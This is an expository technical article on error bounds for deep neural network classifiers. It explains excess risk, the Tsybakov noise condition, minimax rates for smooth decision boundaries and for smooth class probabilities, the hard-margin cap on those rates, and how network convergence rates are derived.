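# The curse of dimensionality in error bounds for deep network classifiers

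## Excess risk, smoothness and label noise

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. Statistical learning theory studies how quickly a rule fitted to examples approaches the best possible rule as the number of examples grows. Its results are error bounds, which guarantee that after n examples the rule's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most some function of n. The curse of dimensionality is the weakening of these bounds as the number of values in each input grows. Trained deep neural networks classify photographs well, but many published bounds for them weaken so steeply that they guarantee almost no learning for inputs the size of a small photograph.

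That mismatch has two parts. Some network bounds are slower than the best rate that any method can guarantee, a benchmark dating to work by Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov in the 1990s. The benchmark is also far slower than the rate trained networks appear to achieve on real images. Better proofs can close the first gap, but closing the second requires different assumptions about the data.

### Excess risk

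In binary classification, each input x comes with a label, 0 or 1. The input is a list of d numbers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so x is a point in a d-dimensional cube. The learner sees n input-label pairs drawn independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. The class probability η(x) is the probability that an input x has label 1, and it can lie strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if label 1 means "cat" and seven in ten photographs with a certain blurred appearance show cats, η is 0.7 for those photographs.

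The Bayes classifier, which requires knowing η, predicts 1 where η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. It has the lowest possible probability of error, but it still errs when the less probable label occurs. Theorists therefore judge a learned classifier by its excess risk, its probability of error minus that of the Bayes classifier. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Zhang, Shi and Zhou, 2025) points out that this gives a common scale, because the lowest attainable excess risk is always zero even though the lowest attainable error varies between distributions.

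The region where a two-label classifier predicts 1 determines the classifier completely. Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, accordingly treated classification as the estimation of a set. Write G for the learned region, G* for the Bayes region, and G△G* for the points that belong to exactly one of them. Then

excess risk of G = ∫ |2η(x) − 1| dP(x), taken over G△G*,

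where P is the distribution of the inputs. The reason fits in a line. At a point x, predicting 1 errs with probability 1 − η(x) and predicting 0 errs with probability η(x), and these differ by |2η(x) − 1|. Points where the two classifiers agree contribute nothing.

A small example illustrates the identity. Suppose d = 1, the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and η(x) = x. The Bayes classifier switches from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and errs with probability 0.25. A learned classifier that switches at 0.6 disagrees with it on a tenth of the inputs, and its excess risk is the integral of 2x − 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, which is 0.01. Adding up its errors directly, 0.18 from inputs below 0.6 and 0.08 from inputs above, gives 0.26, which is also 0.01 more than the Bayes error. If η is instead a step, equal to 0.1 left of the midpoint and 0.9 right of it, the same learned classifier has an excess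 risk of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, eight times as much. The excess risk from a misplaced boundary therefore depends on how η behaves near it, which the noise condition below quantifies.

### Rates, and what a minimax rate means

Most bounds have the form C·n^(−r), where r is the rate exponent and C is the prefactor. Halving such a bound takes 2^(1/r) times as many examples, which is twice as many when r = 1, four times as many when r = 1/2, and about a thousand times as many when r = 0.1. Authors in this field call any rate faster than n^(−1/2) a fast rate.

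Many theorems hold only "up to a logarithmic factor", meaning that the proved bound is the stated rate times a power of log n. For instance, Kim, Ohn and Kim (2018), in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, proved bounds with (log³ n)/n where the ideal result would have 1/n. Powers of log n grow more slowly than any power of n, so they do not change r, but they are not small at realistic sample sizes. At a million examples, log³ n is about 2,600, so (log³ n)/n is as large as 1/n would be for a sample of about 380. Such factors can also be hard to remove. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* addresses a logarithmic gap between the best known upper and lower bounds that stayed open for decades.

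The minimax rate is the benchmark for excess risk bounds. For a given class of distributions, such as all those with a given smoothness, it is the fastest rate at which any learning method can drive its worst-case expected excess risk over the class to zero as the sample size n grows. Proving that the rate is n^(−r) takes two bounds. The upper bound shows that some method has expected excess risk of at most C·n^(−r) on every distribution in the class. The lower bound shows that every method, regardless of its computation time, has expected excess risk of at least c·n^(−r) on some distribution in the class.

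If the minimax rate is slow, no faster rate can be proved from the stated assumptions alone, for networks or any other method. Learning can still be fast on a particular problem, because the worst-case distribution may change with the method and with n.

### Why dimension hurts

If the unit cube is divided into cells of side 1/10, there are 100 cells in two dimensions, 10 billion in ten dimensions and 10^100 in a hundred. Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for searches over such grids. Images often have far more than a hundred dimensions. Kim and colleagues ran experiments on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each image is in colour and measures 32 by 32 pixels, which gives it 3,072 dimensions, and with only 73,257 training images, nearly every cell of the grid is empty.

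A learner that has no example near x must infer η(x) from examples further away, which works only if η, or the boundary between the classes, changes gradually. Hölder smoothness makes this condition precise. A function has smoothness β if its Taylor polynomial at any point x, built from its derivatives there and of the highest degree below β, matches the function at any other point x′ to within a constant times ‖x − x′‖^β. Roughly, β counts bounded derivatives. A function with β = 1 has limited slope, and one with β = 2 also has a slope that changes at a limited rate.

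Suppose η has smoothness β and the learner fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels in each cell of side h. The approximation error is then of order h^β. A typical cell holds about n·h^d examples, so the sampling error is of order 1/√(n·h^d). Smaller cells reduce the approximation error but increase the sampling error. The two balance when h is n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives an error in η of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method improves on this rate for estimating a smooth function. With β = 2 and d = 100, the error shrinks as n^(−1/52), so halving it takes 2^52 times as many examples, about 4.5 quadrillion. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) states that, because the rate is optimal, the only way around it is to assume more structure. The best rates for classification have a different form, but d is also in the denominator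 of their exponents.

### Smooth boundary or smooth η

In classification, one can assume that η is smooth, as in the calculation above, or that the decision boundary is smooth, without assuming anything about η away from that boundary. The standard model for a smooth boundary is the boundary fragment, in which the Bayes region consists of all points on or below the graph of a function b of smoothness β, meaning those with x_d ≤ b(x_1, …, x_{d−1}). Kim and colleagues also allow intersections and unions of several such regions.

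Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) stress in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* that neither assumption implies the other. If η jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 across a straight line, the boundary is infinitely smooth but η is discontinuous. Conversely, with two inputs, η(x) = 1/2 + (x_2³ − (x_1 − 1/2)²)/4 is a polynomial and so has derivatives of every order, but it equals 1/2 along the curve x_2 = |x_1 − 1/2|^(2/3), which has a cusp at x_1 = 1/2. This boundary has smoothness of only 2/3.

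The choice also affects the entropy of the class of problems, a measure of its richness. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of candidates needed to approximate every member of the class to within δ. It grows like δ^(−(d−1)/β) for boundary fragments and like δ^(−d/β) for smooth η. The first exponent has d−1 in place of d because the boundary is a surface in the cube and so has one dimension fewer.

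Assumptions on η naturally suit plug-in classifiers, which estimate η and predict 1 wherever the estimate is at least 1/2. Assumptions on the decision boundary suit direct methods, which search a collection of regions for the one that best separates the labels. Audibert and Tsybakov showed that direct methods are not inherently faster to converge, as theorists had believed for some years, partly because published rates under boundary assumptions looked better than rates under assumptions on η. They observed that this comparison was not quite legitimate, since the two sets of rates concerned different classes of distributions. Comparing any two rates that contain the same β likewise requires checking whether β describes the smoothness of η or of the boundary.

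### The noise condition

Near the boundary η is close to 1/2, labels are close to coin flips, and examples carry little information about which side is which. The Tsybakov noise condition limits how many inputs lie in that uninformative zone. It holds with noise exponent α if, for all small t > 0,

P(|2η(X) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α.

Some authors write |η(X) − 1/2| instead, which changes only the constant. Audibert and Tsybakov also leave out points where η equals 1/2, since both predictions are equally good there.

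In one dimension, with evenly spread inputs, the exponent α describes how η behaves near 1/2. When α = 0, the condition does not restrict η. When α is near 0, η can flatten as it approaches 1/2 and stay close to it over a wide stretch. When α = 1, η crosses 1/2 at a steady slope, as in the example η(x) = x. When α is infinite, η jumps across 1/2 and takes no values in a band around it, which is the hard margin case.

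Labels can be noisy even when α is large. If η is 0.4 on one side of the boundary and 0.6 on the other, α is infinite, yet the Bayes classifier is wrong 40% of the time. The condition concerns only how η crosses 1/2. Noise-free labels, where η is always 0 or 1, are a special case of the hard margin.

The gain from a large α is easiest to see for a plug-in classifier. If its estimate of η is within δ of the truth everywhere, it can disagree with the Bayes classifier only where η is within δ of 1/2. The condition limits the probability of that region to the order of δ^α, and each disagreement there raises the probability of error at that point by at most 2δ. The excess risk is therefore at most of order δ^(1+α). With δ = 0.1 and constants aside, that is 0.1 for α = 0 but 0.01 for α = 1. A larger α reduces the excess risk caused by a given error in estimating η, but it leaves the family of possible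 functions η as rich as before, a point that *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) repeats for a quite different kind of classifier.

Tsybakov himself worked mainly with another parameter, κ, which links two ways of measuring a mistake. Let D be the probability that an input falls in G△G*, where the learned classifier and the Bayes classifier disagree. His margin assumption states that the excess risk is at least a constant times D^κ, and he showed that the noise condition implies it with

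κ = (1 + α)/α, or equivalently α = 1/(κ − 1).

This is because, for any threshold t, the disagreement where |2η − 1| ≤ t has probability at most C·t^α, and the rest adds more than t to the excess risk per unit of probability. The excess risk is therefore at least t·(D − C·t^α). Choosing t proportional to D^(1/α) makes this a constant times D^(1+1/α). The earlier examples are consistent with this bound. With η(x) = x, α is 1 and κ is 2, and a disagreement of 0.1 gave an excess risk of 0.01, its square. With the step, κ is 1, and the excess risk was proportional to the disagreement. With a plateau, κ goes to infinity. A misplaced boundary then adds very little excess risk, but the labels near it are so uninformative that the learner misplaces it badly, and the guaranteed rate is slower overall.

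The meaning of κ differs between papers. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Networks in a Classification Setting* (Meyer, 2022) follows Tsybakov's usage, in which κ = 1 is the easiest case. *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses κ for the noise exponent itself, so its easiest case is κ = ∞. It also states the noise condition in terms of the difference between the two classes' densities, which is equivalent when the input density is bounded above and below by positive constants.

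| Work | Symbol | Value in terms of α | Easiest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audibert and Tsybakov | α | α | ∞ |
| Tsybakov | κ | (1 + α)/α | 1 |
| Meyer | κ | (1 + α)/α | 1 |
| Kim and colleagues | q | α | ∞ |
| Zhang and colleagues | s | α | ∞ |
| Hu and colleagues | κ | α | ∞ |

The smoothness of η limits the noise exponent α when η crosses 1/2 in a region with plenty of inputs. If η has bounded slope there, it stays within t of 1/2 on a strip of width at least proportional to t, so α cannot exceed 1. Audibert and Tsybakov proved more generally that when α·min(1, β) exceeds 1, η cannot cross 1/2 in the interior of a region where the input density stays above a positive constant. A smooth η with a hard margin needs something like a gap without inputs between the classes.

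Zhang and colleagues consider a large α reasonable for images, arguing that most images clearly belong to one class. Kim and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that most of its estimated class probabilities on test images were very close to 0 or 1. This suggests a large α, but the evidence is weak because the probabilities are the network's own estimates, and networks trained this way are often overconfident.

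### Network classes and losses

The networks in these theorems use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants and applies the ReLU. The last layer returns a single number f(x), whose sign gives the prediction. Theorists define a class of these networks by setting upper limits on four quantities: the depth L (number of layers), the width N (units per layer), the number S of non-zero weights, and the largest absolute weight B. They usually let some of these limits grow with n.

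The four limits matter because they control entropy. In a bound that Kim and colleagues use, the logarithm of the number of networks needed to approximate the whole class to within δ is at most

2L(S + 1)·log[(L + 1)(N + 1)·max(B, 1)/δ].

The depth and the number of non-zero weights multiply the bound, while width and weight size enter only through the logarithm. A larger class can approximate the Bayes classifier more closely, but choosing a good classifier from it takes more data. Meyer allows only weights between −1 and 1 that are multiples of a small power of 1/2, so the class of regions is finite and its members can be counted.

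The usual way to choose a classifier is empirical risk minimisation, which takes the member of the class with the lowest average loss on the training data. The theory is simplest when the loss counts errors, but minimising that count is NP-hard in general. Meyer analyses this minimiser and acknowledges that computing it is typically not feasible.

Practitioners minimise a surrogate loss instead. Recode the labels as −1 and 1, so that z = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z), and the logistic loss, which gives the commonly used cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−z)). Given unlimited data and an unrestricted class of functions, minimising either loss leads to the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier itself, equal to 1 or −1 everywhere, minimises the expected hinge loss. The log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), minimises the expected logistic loss, and its sign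 gives the Bayes classifier. Where η = 0.9, the hinge minimiser is 1 and the logistic minimiser is about 2.2. As η approaches 1, the logistic minimiser grows without limit.

Tong Zhang's inequality shows that excess risk is at most the excess expected hinge loss, so a convergence rate for the hinge loss also holds for excess risk. For the logistic loss, the general bound on excess risk is √2 times the square root of the excess logistic loss, and Zhang and colleagues note that the exponent 1/2 cannot be raised in general. A rate of n^(−1/2) for the excess logistic loss therefore guarantees only a rate of n^(−1/4) for excess risk.

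The penalty hardly shows in experiments. With 5,000 training images per class, Kim and colleagues measured 87.6% accuracy in distinguishing cats from dogs with the hinge loss and 87.9% with the logistic loss. Their theorems, like most such results, concern the exact minimiser over the network class, whereas their experiments used gradient-based training, which may stop at a poor local minimum.

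## Lower bounds on what any classifier can achieve

In *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) derived the minimax rate for smooth decision boundaries. The only earlier study they knew of, by Marron in 1983, assumed that each class had a smooth input density and obtained the slow rates familiar from density estimation. Mammen and Tsybakov required only the boundary to be smooth and obtained rates faster than n^(−1/2).

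### The rate for a smooth boundary

For boundary fragments of smoothness β and noise exponent α, their rate exponent is

r = β(α + 1) / (β(α + 2) + (d − 1)α).

Mammen and Tsybakov worked with two samples of fixed size, one from each class. Tsybakov extended the result to labelled examples drawn at random and wrote the exponent r as κ/(2κ + ρ − 1), where κ = (1 + α)/α and ρ = (d − 1)/β. The entropy exponent for boundary fragments, ρ, measures how complicated the boundary may be. When ρ is close to 0 and α is large, r is close to 1.

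The upper bound comes from empirical risk minimisation, in which the learner picks the boundary fragment with the fewest training errors. Let E be the chosen fragment's excess risk and D the probability that it disagrees with the Bayes classifier. The fragment makes no more training errors than the Bayes classifier, although its true error probability is higher by E. Chance fluctuations in the training data must therefore be at least as large as E. Only training points on which the two classifiers disagree contribute to these fluctuations. The fluctuations would be about √(D/n) for a fragment fixed in advance, but they rise to about D^((1−ρ)/2)/√n because the learner searches a whole class of fragments, provided ρ is less than 1.

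The noise condition makes D at most of order E^(1/κ). Substituting this shows that E is at most of order E^((1−ρ)/(2κ))/√n, and solving for E gives n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−1)). This rate is faster than n^(−1/2) because a smaller excess risk means fewer disputed points, which in turn limits the fluctuations that allow excess risk.

Nobody knows how to search all boundary fragments efficiently, except in a few special cases. Tsybakov replaced the full class with a finite net of regions. The net's spacing, of order n^(−1/(1+ρ)), does not depend on the noise exponent α, so the learner does not need to know α. He also gave a procedure for choosing among several possible values of ρ, which adds a logarithmic factor to the error bound.

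Tsybakov's upper bound requires ρ < 1, or d − 1 < β, because the fluctuation term D^((1−ρ)/2) shrinks with D only when ρ is below 1. Within this range r is above 1/2 for every positive α, so the guaranteed rate is faster than n^(−1/2). But the range is narrow, since the boundary needs roughly more than two bounded derivatives with three inputs, more than ten with eleven inputs, and more than 3,071 with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph.

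The lower bound holds for every β and d without that restriction, so it is easy to quote the formula as the best achievable rate in cases that Tsybakov's upper bound does not cover. For example, *Sharp Rate of Convergence for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls it "the optimal risk bound" and assumes only that β and the noise exponent are positive.

### Bumps too small to detect

The proof of the lower bound uses a family of classification problems that differ only in small details of the boundary. Each problem starts from a flat boundary at x_d = 1/2, with the space of the other d − 1 coordinates divided into M^(d−1) cells of side 1/M. In each cell, a coin flip determines whether the boundary stays flat or has a bump. The smoothness condition limits a bump about 1/M wide to a height of about M^(−β).

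To classify well, a learner must work out which cells have bumps. The proof makes this as hard as the noise condition permits by keeping η close to 1/2 near the boundary. At a distance v from the boundary, |2η − 1| is of order v^(1/α), so inside a bump it is at most of order M^(−β/α).

The next step is to count the evidence about a single bump. Its volume is about M^(−(d−1)−β), so about n·M^(−(d−1)−β) of the examples fall inside it. Their labels behave like tosses of a coin with a bias of at most M^(−β/α), and detecting a bias of size s takes about 1/s² tosses. The bump therefore stays hidden as long as

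n · M^(−(d−1)−β) · M^(−2β/α)

is at most about 1.

Larger bumps add more excess risk when the learner misses them, so the proof uses the smallest M at which the learner cannot reliably detect them, which is about n^(α/(β(α+2)+(d−1)α)). The learner can then do little better than guess in each cell. Wrong guesses affect inputs with a total probability of order M^(−β), and the excess risk per unit of that probability is of order M^(−β/α). The total excess risk is therefore of order M^(−β(1+1/α)), and substituting the value of M gives n^(−r) with the exponent r above.

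Mammen and Tsybakov give the argument for two inputs and use the Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, for the detection step. If adding a bump changes the distribution of one example by a squared Hellinger distance of about 1/n, no test on n examples can reliably detect the bump. Assouad's lemma, a standard result, then combines the separate guesses into a bound on the worst case.

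With a hard margin the calculation is shorter. Here η jumps at the boundary, so even a single example inside a bump is informative, and the bump stays hidden only if it contains about one example or none. That requires n·M^(−(d−1)−β) to be about 1. Missing the bumps costs about M^(−β), because every misclassified input now adds a fixed amount to the excess risk. The resulting exponent is

β / (β + d − 1),

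which is also the limit of r as α goes to infinity. Tsybakov's lower bound includes this case, using a construction that he and Korostelev had developed for estimating the edges of regions.

The theorem concerns a fixed d with n tending to infinity, and it gives no value for the prefactor.

### The rate for smooth η

Audibert and Tsybakov used the same technique for smooth η, but put the bumps in η itself. They divided the cube into q^d cells and set η about q^(−β) above or below 1/2 in the middle of a cell, choosing the direction by a coin flip. Because these cells fill the whole cube, the exponents for smooth η contain d instead of d − 1.

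The minimax rate then depends on how the inputs are spread. Audibert and Tsybakov's "mild" assumption sets an upper limit on the input density but lets it fall to zero. The minimax exponent is then

β(α + 1) / (β(α + 2) + d),

and the upper and lower bounds match for every positive α, β and d. This exponent approaches 1 as α grows but never reaches it. Their "strong" assumption adds that the density stays above a positive constant wherever inputs occur. Under that assumption a plug-in classifier attains the larger exponent β(α + 1)/(2β + d), and the lower bound matches it when αβ is at most d. Both assumptions also exclude input regions with extremely thin spikes.

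The difference comes from the construction used in the proof. The noise condition limits the total probability of the cells with bumps to about q^(−αβ). If the density can approach zero, the proof can put a bump in every cell and thin out the inputs there to meet this limit. Each cell then receives few examples, so fairly large deviations of η from 1/2 go undetected. If the density must stay bounded away from zero, the proof can place bumps in only about q^(d−αβ) cells. Once αβ exceeds d, that number drops below one and the argument fails.

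Under the strong assumption, the guaranteed rate can be faster than 1/n, which researchers had believed to be the limit. The exponent exceeds 1 when (α − 1)β > d. Audibert and Tsybakov give the condition as αβ > d, which is necessary but not sufficient. For instance, with α = 1, β = 4 and d = 3, αβ exceeds d but the exponent is only 8/11.

Such fast rates occur only in unusual problems. In Audibert and Tsybakov's example, the inputs are uniform on a ball and η(x) = 1/2 − C‖x‖². This η is infinitely differentiable, and the noise exponent α is d/2. For d = 10, the exponent in the rate is 6β/(2β + 10), which approaches 3 as β grows. But η is below 1/2 everywhere except at the centre of the ball, so the only thing to learn is that label 0 is always the better prediction. Other such examples are similarly restricted, because a smooth η cannot cross 1/2 where inputs are plentiful when α is large.

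Zhang and colleagues have since proved matching upper and lower bounds for functions η composed of simpler ones. They also observe that the noise condition does not in general speed up convergence of the excess logistic loss. It helps when error is measured by counting misclassifications, as it is for all the exponents in this section.

### Rough boundaries and the hard-margin cap

A larger noise exponent α is a stronger assumption that fewer distributions satisfy, so the best guaranteed rate should improve or stay the same. Both exponents for smooth η do rise with α, but the exponent r for smooth boundaries rises only when β exceeds d − 1.

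At α = 0, r equals 1/2 for all β and d. As α grows, r moves steadily towards β/(β + d − 1), which is above 1/2 if β > d − 1 and below 1/2 if β < d − 1. If β = d − 1, r is 1/2 for every α. Mammen and Tsybakov noted that in a related case, regions in the plane with a monotone boundary, ρ is 1 and the optimal rate is n^(−1/2) regardless of α.

When β is less than d − 1, the formula implies that a stronger assumption makes the best guarantee worse, which cannot be true of a minimax rate. A hard-margin distribution has no inputs with η near 1/2, so it also satisfies the noise condition for every finite α. In Tsybakov's version of the condition, it does so with the same constants, because the excess risk is at least a constant times D, and D, being a probability, is at least D^κ. The class of distributions with noise exponent α therefore contains the hard-margin distributions. Since no method can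 guarantee an exponent above β/(β + d − 1) for hard-margin distributions, none can do so for the larger class.

Scott and Nowak (2004) made this argument explicitly in *Minimax-Optimal Classification with Dyadic Decision Trees*, concluding that Tsybakov's noise condition can speed up learning only when ρ < 1. They described a "phase shift" at ρ = 1, where a learner goes from gaining by excluding distributions with high noise near the boundary, for simpler boundaries, to gaining by excluding those with low noise, for more complicated ones.

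They acknowledged that this may seem counter-intuitive. The bump construction helps to explain it. When the boundary is rough, the hidden bumps are numerous and comparatively large, and most contain too few examples to be detected even when the labels are clear. Missing a bump adds much more error if η jumps at the boundary than if η stays near 1/2 inside the bump, where either label is almost equally good. Low noise therefore lowers the Bayes classifier's own error but increases the error added by disagreeing with it.

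The cap is attainable. Mammen and Tsybakov's first theorem includes the case ρ > 1, where empirical risk minimisation over all boundary fragments attains the rate n^(−1/(1+ρ)) for every α. Written out, this is n^(−β/(β+d−1)), exactly the hard-margin rate. The part of their proof that bounds the excess risk in this case uses only the entropy of the class and never the noise condition. For boundary fragments and bounded input densities, the minimax exponent is therefore the smaller of

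β(α + 1) / (β(α + 2) + (d − 1)α) and β / (β + d − 1),

with an extra factor of log n in the upper bound when β = d − 1.

This is consistent with Mammen and Tsybakov's remark that their rate for ρ > 1 is not optimal, because their faster rate applies to a smaller class of distributions. For boundary fragments, they set α = 1 and require the difference between the two class densities to change at a limited rate in the last coordinate, which rules out jumps at the boundary. Moving the boundary by a small distance v then adds only about v² to the excess risk, whereas a jump would make it add about v. With this extra assumption, a search over a suitable finite set of regions achieves the exponent 2β/(3β + d − 1) for every β. This is the usual formula with α = 1, and their lower bound shows that it is optimal for the smaller class.

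A practical method also reaches the cap when β is at most 1. Scott and Nowak studied dyadic decision trees, which repeatedly cut a box in half along one coordinate and assign a label to each final piece. These trees attain the rate ((log n)/n)^(β/(β+d−1)) and can be built without knowing β or which coordinate of the boundary is a function of the others. The exact algorithm's running time grows exponentially with d, and Scott and Nowak warn that shortcuts may be necessary when d exceeds about 15.

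### What it takes to recover the usual formula

Tsybakov and van de Geer (2005), in *Square Root Penalty*, give an upper bound that covers every ρ > 0, including very rough boundaries. Their classifier attains the rate in the usual formula up to a logarithmic factor. Kim and colleagues cite this result as reaching Tsybakov's lower bound for any smoothness, and explain that their own network rate does not reach it.

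The result depends on an additional assumption. Tsybakov's noise condition requires only that the excess risk be at least a constant times D^κ. Tsybakov and van de Geer also require it to be at most a constant times v^κ, where v is the greatest vertical distance between a candidate boundary and the true one. Hard-margin distributions violate this upper bound whenever κ is greater than 1, because raising the boundary by v everywhere adds about v to their excess risk, which exceeds any fixed multiple of v^κ for small enough v. The assumption therefore excludes the distributions responsible for the cap.

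Scott and Nowak doubted that such a two-sided condition is ever necessary. Their alternative requires a small excess risk only for the tree that best approximates the Bayes classifier at each resolution. They combined it with a "box-counting" assumption, which says that when a grid divides the cube into m^d boxes, the boundary passes through at most a constant times m^(d−1) of them. This allows boundaries with several separate pieces and any orientation. Under both assumptions, the minimax exponent is κ/(2κ + d − 2), up to a logarithmic factor, which is the usual formula with β = 1.

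Scott and Nowak proved that every boundary fragment with smoothness 1 satisfies the box-counting assumption, but *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* still lists the general connection between this assumption and classical smoothness assumptions as unclear. Proofs for networks also need extra conditions. Meyer uses one that acts as a requirement for the "correct noise exponent", and Hu and colleagues use a localised version of the noise condition.

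### Two cases in numbers

The table takes α = 1 and compares a smooth boundary in three dimensions with a rougher one in eleven, then gives the corresponding exponents for smooth η. In the first two rows β is the smoothness of the boundary, and in the last two it is the smoothness of η. The data factor is the number by which the sample size must be multiplied to cut the bound on excess risk to a tenth.

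| Exponent | β = 4, d = 3 | Data factor | β = 2, d = 11 | Data factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth boundary, usual formula | 0.571 | 56 | 0.250 | 10,000 |
| Smooth boundary, hard-margin cap | 0.667 | 32 | 0.167 | 1,000,000 |
| Smooth η, density may fall to zero | 0.533 | 75 | 0.235 | 18,000 |
| Smooth η, density stays above a positive constant | 0.727 | 24 | 0.267 | 5,600 |

In the three-dimensional case β exceeds d − 1, so the usual formula is the minimax exponent and the cap has no effect. The value 0.571 is 4/7, the same optimal rate that Mammen and Tsybakov found for convex regions in the plane, which also have ρ = 1/2. The value 0.727 for smooth η comes only from an upper bound on the error, because αβ is greater than d in that case and the lower bound does not apply.

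In the eleven-dimensional case, d − 1 is 10 and β is only 2. The usual formula implies that 10,000 times as much data will cut the excess risk tenfold. Over the whole class, the same reduction actually takes a million times as much data. The smaller figure holds only under an additional assumption, such as Tsybakov and van de Geer's, that excludes hard-margin distributions.

Ignoring constants, a sample of one million examples cannot reveal hard-margin bumps about 0.32 wide and 0.1 high. The ten-dimensional base has room for about 100,000 of them, and each contains one example on average. Reducing the height of the hidden bumps to 0.01 requires shrinking their width to 0.1. There are then ten billion bumps, each a tenth as high, and an average of one example per bump requires 10^12 examples, a million times as many as before.

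For small colour photographs, with d = 3,072 and β = 2, the usual formula with α = 1 gives an exponent of 0.0013 and the cap gives 0.00065. Halving the excess risk would take about 10^232 times as much data under the formula and 10^462 times as much under the cap. Whether a network bound counts as optimal depends on which rate is used, but at either rate the excess risk would not fall noticeably with any real collection of images.

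## Guarantees for networks on smooth problems

Kim and colleagues first posted their bounds for ReLU networks in 2018 and published them in 2021. They studied the network with the lowest average hinge loss in a class whose size grows with n, and proved one theorem for a smooth boundary and one for smooth η. Without the logarithmic factors, the exponents are

smooth boundary: β(α + 1) / (β(α + 2) + (d − 1)(α + 1)),

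smooth η: β(α + 1) / (β(α + 2) + d).

The exponent for smooth η equals the minimax exponent for input densities that may fall to zero. The exponent for a smooth boundary is smaller than usual because its formula has (d − 1)(α + 1) instead of (d − 1)α. Both results come from nearly the same calculation.

### Balancing two costs for a smooth boundary

Extra weights reduce the approximation error, which is the excess risk of the best network in the class, but increase the estimation error, which comes from picking a worse network based on a finite sample.

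The approximation error depends on how closely a network can approximate the boundary function b, which has smoothness β and takes d − 1 coordinates. Fitting a low-degree polynomial to b in each cell of side 1/M leaves an error of order M^(−β) and requires M^(d−1) polynomials. Deep ReLU networks can approximate these polynomials with a number of non-zero weights proportional to the number of cells, up to a logarithmic factor. A network with W weights can therefore place the boundary within about W^(−β/(d−1)) of its true height. With β = 2 and d = 11, a million weights leave an error of about 0.06.

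The network must then turn this estimated boundary into a decision. The Bayes classifier jumps at the boundary, but a ReLU network is continuous, so Kim and colleagues use a steep ramp. Let z be the height of the estimated boundary above the input, and v the width of the ramp. The combination

max(0, z/v) − max(0, z/v − 1)

is 0 for negative z, rises to 1 as z goes from 0 to v, and stays at 1 from there on. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives outputs of −1 and 1 everywhere except on the ramp. A steep ramp needs large weights, but these are cheap because weight size enters the entropy bound only through a logarithm.

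If v is about as small as the error in the boundary, the network differs from the Bayes classifier only in a thin strip along the boundary. The strip has volume δ, of order W^(−β/(d−1)), and if the input density is bounded, the probability that an input falls in the strip is of the same order. For a network f with outputs between −1 and 1, the excess hinge risk is the average of |f(x) − f*(x)|·|2η(x) − 1|, where f* is the Bayes classifier with labels −1 and 1. The proof in effect replaces |2η(x) − 1| by 1, its largest possible value, so its bound on the excess risk is of order δ even if the two labels are almost equally likely in the strip.

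The estimation cost follows from the same fluctuation argument as Tsybakov's bound for boundary fragments. For a class with W weights, the fluctuations that can hide an excess risk of E are of order √(V·W/n), where V measures how much the network's loss varies around the loss of the Bayes classifier. The noise condition makes V at most of order E^(α/(α+1)). Kim and colleagues take the hinge-loss version of this inequality from earlier work by Steinwart and Scovel. Solving for E gives an estimation cost of order

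(W/n)^((α+1)/(α+2)).

This is √(W/n) when α = 0 and W/n with a hard margin. The improvement depends on using V, because a cruder argument that bounds the largest fluctuation over the whole class without V cannot give a rate faster than n^(−1/2) for any α. Zhang and colleagues found that a published rate for convolutional networks is slow because it relies on this cruder argument.

The best number of weights makes the two costs equal:

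W^(−β/(d−1)) = (W/n)^((α+1)/(α+2)).

The solution is W = n^((d−1)(α+1)/(β(α+2)+(d−1)(α+1))), and substituting it into either side gives the exponent in the theorem. With β = 2, d = 11 and α = 1, W grows as n^0.77. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 41,000 weights for a million examples. With β = 4 and d = 3, W grows only as n^0.25, or about 32 weights for the same number of examples.

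The full bound has (log³ n)/n in place of 1/n. One logarithm comes from the depth, which grows like log n. Another comes from the extra weights this depth requires, and the third from the entropy bound. In the eleven-dimensional case, with a prefactor of 1, the bound for a million examples is 0.12 without the logarithms and 0.40 with them.

Choosing W this way requires knowing α and β, which are unknown in practice. Kim and colleagues sketch a remedy in which the learner trains networks of several sizes on one part of the sample and keeps the one that does best on the rest. This selection adds an error of order 1/m, where m is the number of held-out examples, so a small held-out part is enough to preserve the rate.

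### Why smooth η loses nothing

The theorem for smooth η has the same estimation error term but a different approximation error term. The network now approximates η itself, a function of all d coordinates, and with W weights, its error ξ is of order W^(−β/d). Kim and colleagues then apply a ramp of slope 1/ξ, centred near 1/2, to the estimate of η. The resulting network agrees exactly with the Bayes classifier wherever |2η(x) − 1| exceeds 4ξ.

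Only the inputs with |2η(x) − 1| ≤ 4ξ remain. As with plug-in classifiers, the noise condition then limits the approximation cost to the order of ξ^(1+α), or W^(−β(1+α)/d). Setting it equal to the estimation cost gives

W = n^(d/(β(α+2)+d))

and an excess risk of order n^(−β(α+1)/(β(α+2)+d)), which is the minimax rate.

A small error in η can change the predicted label only where η is close to 1/2, and a wrong label there barely raises the probability of misclassification. But η may jump at the boundary, so a small error in the boundary can mislabel points where η is far from 1/2.

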